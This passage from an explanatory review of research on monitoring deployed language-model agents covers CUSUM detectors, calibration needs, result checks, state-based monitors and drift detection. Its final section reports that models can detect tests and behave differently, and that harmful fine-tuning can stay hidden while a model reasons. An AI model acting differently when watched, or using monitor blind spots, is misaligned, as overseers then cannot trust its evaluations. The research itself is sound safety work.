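The same limit appeared on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by other researchers' agents. The monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught 4.8% of failures, which is no better than flagging runs at random. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error. The monitor caught 51% of the failed runs that continued for at least nine steps after the error.

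#### Failures nobody planted

Dubey also ran 30 tasks without introducing any failures, using a high temperature, which makes the model pick its words more randomly. Eleven runs failed. Seven agents stopped without an answer, three invented a count, and one gave an answer its sources did not support. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROCs on the whole set were between 0.31 and 0.42, at or below chance.

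With 11 failures and 19 successes, a useless score would have a standard error of about 0.11. The result is therefore weak evidence that the monitors were worse than guessing, but it does not support the idea that success on planted failures carries over to natural ones. Also, if an agent stops, there are no later steps in which CUSUM could accumulate evidence.

### Recalibrating for every deployment

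Dubey fitted a monitor to runs by Qwen 2.5 and then tested it on runs by Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it to healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885. The original monitor had in a sense detected a real change, because Llama writes and acts differently from Qwen, but that change was harmless, and the false alarms made the planted failures hard to distinguish.

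A change of model is an obvious reason to refit the monitor, and Dubey also advises collecting the healthy runs under the exact conditions of use, including the temperature and the set of tools. Even that may not be enough, because in a follow-up test at the high temperature, the monitor falsely flagged 36% of good runs although its reference runs used the same temperature.

Refitting takes seconds, so most of the work is collecting runs and confirming that they succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows how many successful runs a guarantee needs. Its method turns another program's scores for an agent's steps into an alarm. It sets the alarm threshold using the highest value that its test statistic reaches in each successful calibration run. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the monitor will flag at most 5% of successful runs. With n calibration runs,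 the chance that all their highest values lie below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ. This chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least 59. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

The method uses the 59 runs only to set the threshold. It also needs labelled successes and failures to learn its test statistic. Its guarantee holds for new runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so adding a new payment tool can invalidate the guarantee when it would be most useful.

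Other signals carry over better. Pan and colleagues trained a failure predictor on four categories of website and tested it on a fifth, for example on travel sites after training on shops, developer tools, health services and social sites. The average AUROC differed by only 0.0005 from that of predictors trained on the same number of runs from the test category. Repeated clicks are probably a bad sign on any website, whereas the wording of a normal step depends on the model that wrote it.

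This is the most direct test of new surroundings among these studies, but the sites were new to the failure predictor and not necessarily to the agents. Pan and colleagues also trained the predictor on failed runs, in which another language model had marked the first serious error that the agent never corrected, so a company with only healthy runs could not train it. Detection was also modest. When they allowed the predictor to stop 20% of successful runs, it caught about 44% of failures on each of two benchmarks using their best set of features.

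### Checking the results instead

For some failures, an operator doesn't need a statistical monitor. If the refund agent says that three items cost 60 dollars in total, a few lines of code can add up the prices that the database returned. Dubey wrote three checks of this kind:

- recompute the stated total from the tool results that the agent received;
- confirm that the agent made every call the task requires;
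- confirm that each tool result has a form that the tool can produce.

The first check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% and falsely flagged 11 of the 63 good runs (17%). Adding the check for required calls raised the share caught to 96%.

Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which biases the results in their favour. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, the total check caught 54% of failures, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 93%. There were again no false alarms, but with only 64 good runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama without any adjustment, although that model produced only ten good runs on which to test for false alarms.

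Of the three checks, the one on the form of tool results is the closest to a novelty alarm. It flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs with corrupted context, nearly always within one step. It would flag a renamed field in the payment tool's results, but not a well-formed answer from the wrong policy document.

A failed check also shows what went wrong, which helps the agent fix it. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed, without giving the right answer. The agent then succeeded in 45% of cases, compared with 16% when it simply tried again. Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

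An engineer has to write the checks, and they cover only what that engineer thought of. A newly added insurance tool, for example, has no check until someone writes one. Dubey also tried using a language model to judge each step, which requires no such checks. It caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of good steps. It recognised every changed goal but only 18% of corrupted contexts, while the CUSUM monitor caught all the corrupted contexts in the same data set. An operator who can run both would have a reason to use them together.

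### What the states mean in models that have them

A few studies do describe language models and agents with discrete states, though the states rarely correspond to anything like dry and wet floor.

#### Levels of success

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted hidden Markov models to sequences of right and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 answered benchmark questions in long conversations that kept all earlier questions and replies. For Claude's answers to reading and reasoning questions, the researchers chose three hidden states:

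| State | Share of correct answers | Chance of staying | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.978 | 45 questions |
| 2 | 16% | 0.939 | 16 questions |
| 3 | 66% | 0.952 | 21 questions |

A Hamilton filter could use these figures directly. If Claude is known to be in state 1, two wrong answers in a row raise the probability of state 2 first to 23% and then to 80%. But this filter requires data on whether each answer was right, and in deployment that information usually comes late or not at all.

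The evidence for the states is weak. On held-out questions, the three-state model gave the observed outcomes only 1.24 times the probability that a one-state model gave them. For Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning, the one-state model predicted best. The three-state model also gives a wider range of uncertainty for reliability, but most of the extra width probably comes from having three states to estimate. The range stayed about as wide when the researchers shuffled the answers, which should have destroyed any dependence on order. This weakens their argument that ignoring the order of answers makes reliability estimates overconfident.

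The paper itself says that the states have no physical meaning. A run of hard questions could produce state 2 as easily as a confused conversation could. The study used four familiar benchmarks and did not test new environments.

#### The last action

In the state machines of Cho and colleagues, a state is the agent's latest action, so no state is hidden. The machine for an agent with 24 kinds of action has 25 states, one for each action and one for the start. Across 12 public data sets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. The probability of each next action is estimated from counts, with one added to each count so that no known action has probability zero.

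Suppose that a coding agent has ten kinds of action. Of 100 recorded actions that came right after a search, 70 were edits and 5 were more searches. If we add one to the count for each kind of action, an edit after a search has probability 71/110 and a surprise of 0.6 bits (the same measure as before, with logarithms to base 2). A second search has a surprise of 4.2 bits, and an action that never followed a search has 6.8. An agent stuck in a loop of searches would therefore accumulate surprise quickly.

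With features of this kind, a classifier predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but it learned from runs labelled as successes and failures. The share of a run that the machine could follow predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failed runs mostly consist of familiar moves, so this is another case in which a run can fail without being novel.

For coding agents, Cho and colleagues also tested two simple rules that stop a run early. The rules scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Stopping every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

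In their closest test of an unfamiliar environment, they fed each machine runs from other data sets. The machines could follow at most 51% of the steps in these runs, and the share they could follow separated foreign runs from familiar ones perfectly. The task was easy because other data sets often involve different tools, so a list of known tool names might have done nearly as well. The refund agent's problem is harder because a familiar tool can return unfamiliar content without changing the sequence of actions.

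#### Safety conditions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds Markov chains whose states are combinations of yes/no conditions chosen by experts. For a household agent, the conditions include whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The monitor counts the transitions in recorded runs, computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

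In an invented example, the stove is on and the agent is out of the kitchen. At each step, the agent has a 30% chance of returning, which ends the danger, and a 2% chance of breaking the safety rule. Otherwise nothing changes. The chance that it breaks the rule before it returns is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%, so a monitor that requires a 90% chance of safety does not intervene. In another home, the agent might be three times as likely to break the rule at each step. The true chance would then be 0.06 / 0.36, or about 17%, but a monitor still using the 2% figure would compute 6% and not intervene.

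Wang, Poskitt and colleagues fit each chain to runs collected before deployment and do not update it during use. This can work well in familiar conditions. Adding a warning to the household agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. In a driving simulator, whose driver was not a language model, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Each driving chain was fitted to 30 runs of its own scenario. The researchers acknowledge that 30 runs are far too few for the formal guarantee they derive, and the results do not show how a chain would perform in a scenario it was not fitted to.

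#### Faithful and invented text

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) comes closest to the statistical method described in earlier sections. Itkin models a language model's answer as being in one of two hidden states, faithful to its sources or invented, and uses CUSUM to detect the switch to invention. Itkin estimated from human labels that a faithful token has a 0.4% chance of being followed by an invented one, and that a stretch of invention lasts 11 tokens on average.

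At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. Itkin's best detectors caught less than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The 1.3-token minimum may be too optimistic, because it relies on the same simple normal model of the features that made an ordinary CUSUM slow, at 41 tokens. Answers in the test averaged about 120 tokens, so at this rate the detectors raise roughly one false alarm per faithful answer.

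*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) instead looks for regimes inside the language model, by fitting a switching model to the network's internal activity at the end of each sentence of reasoning. These regimes are lasting ways of reasoning, and measuring them requires access to that internal activity.

None of these studies fits regimes to readings from several known environments and then tests the monitor in a new one, as ice would be for the delivery robot.

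### Watching many runs instead of one

Yao Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor a deployed language model like a production line. Each completed interaction gets a score, for example for correctness, refusal or agreement with a user's correction. Operators then run a change-point detector on the series of scores. An alarm can lead to human review, recalibration or the suspension of a feature.

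This avoids the problem of short tasks, because the series continues from one customer to the next. Suppose the refund agent normally fails in 5% of runs and a change in the order database raises this to 15%. The divergence is 0.07 per run, so for one false alarm in 10,000 runs, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 131 runs. The agent would have failed about 20 customers by then, instead of the usual 7. That is too slow to protect the first customers, but a company with 1,000 refunds a day would detect the change within hours if it learned the outcomes that quickly.

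Xie's article presents an argument, not an experiment, and acknowledges several difficulties. Users react to earlier answers, so successive interactions depend on one another, and the usual guarantees for independent or exchangeable readings do not apply. To address this, Xie suggests looking for changes in the distribution of a score given its past, as versions of CUSUM for dependent readings do. The mix of requests also shifts. For example, more insurance claims would raise the failure rate even if the agent handled every kind of request as well as before. Finally, a fixed reference may be wrong for agents that learn or that their developers update.

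A further objection is that the score may not change when the agent fails. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three language models in 100-turn conversations that required them to keep track of things like a budget or a stock of goods. The questions did not get harder, but accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. The logical coherence of the replies and the agreement between repeated answers fell much less, and the similarity of their wording even rose, because a model that has lost track of the budget can keep calculating consistently from the wrong figure.

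Şenol ran CUSUM and four other detectors on these signals, with thresholds set on conversations without a change. None gave a consistent early warning across the models, partly because the series were short. In a single conversation of 100 turns, these detectors could detect only very large drops. Prevention worked much better. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, their accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

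### Reference data that come from tests

A model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator can look for such changes by periodically asking the model the same set of questions. Because the questions are fixed, a shift in the answers that exceeds the variation between two samples from one model suggests a change in the model rather than in the customers.

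The agent's settings also have to stay the same as when the reference data was recorded. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As long as the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning off, the model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reference data recorded with reasoning on would be little use for monitoring an agent whose operator later turned it off to save money.

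Tests can also mislead if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. According to research that Kaplan reviews, models can often detect when they are being tested, and larger models do so better. In one of these studies, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In another, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Kaplan could not rule out that the medical-advice results depended on such an effect, but found no sign of it, since the questions that looked most like tests shifted no less than the others.

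Reference data collected in tests may not match how the agent behaves with customers. If the agent is more careful in tests, its ordinary behaviour in use may set off alarms from the first day. The company might then raise the threshold until the alarms stop, which would also let the monitor miss larger changes. A safer source of reference data is supervised work on real requests, in which employees approve each payment and the checks on totals and tool results remove the failed runs.
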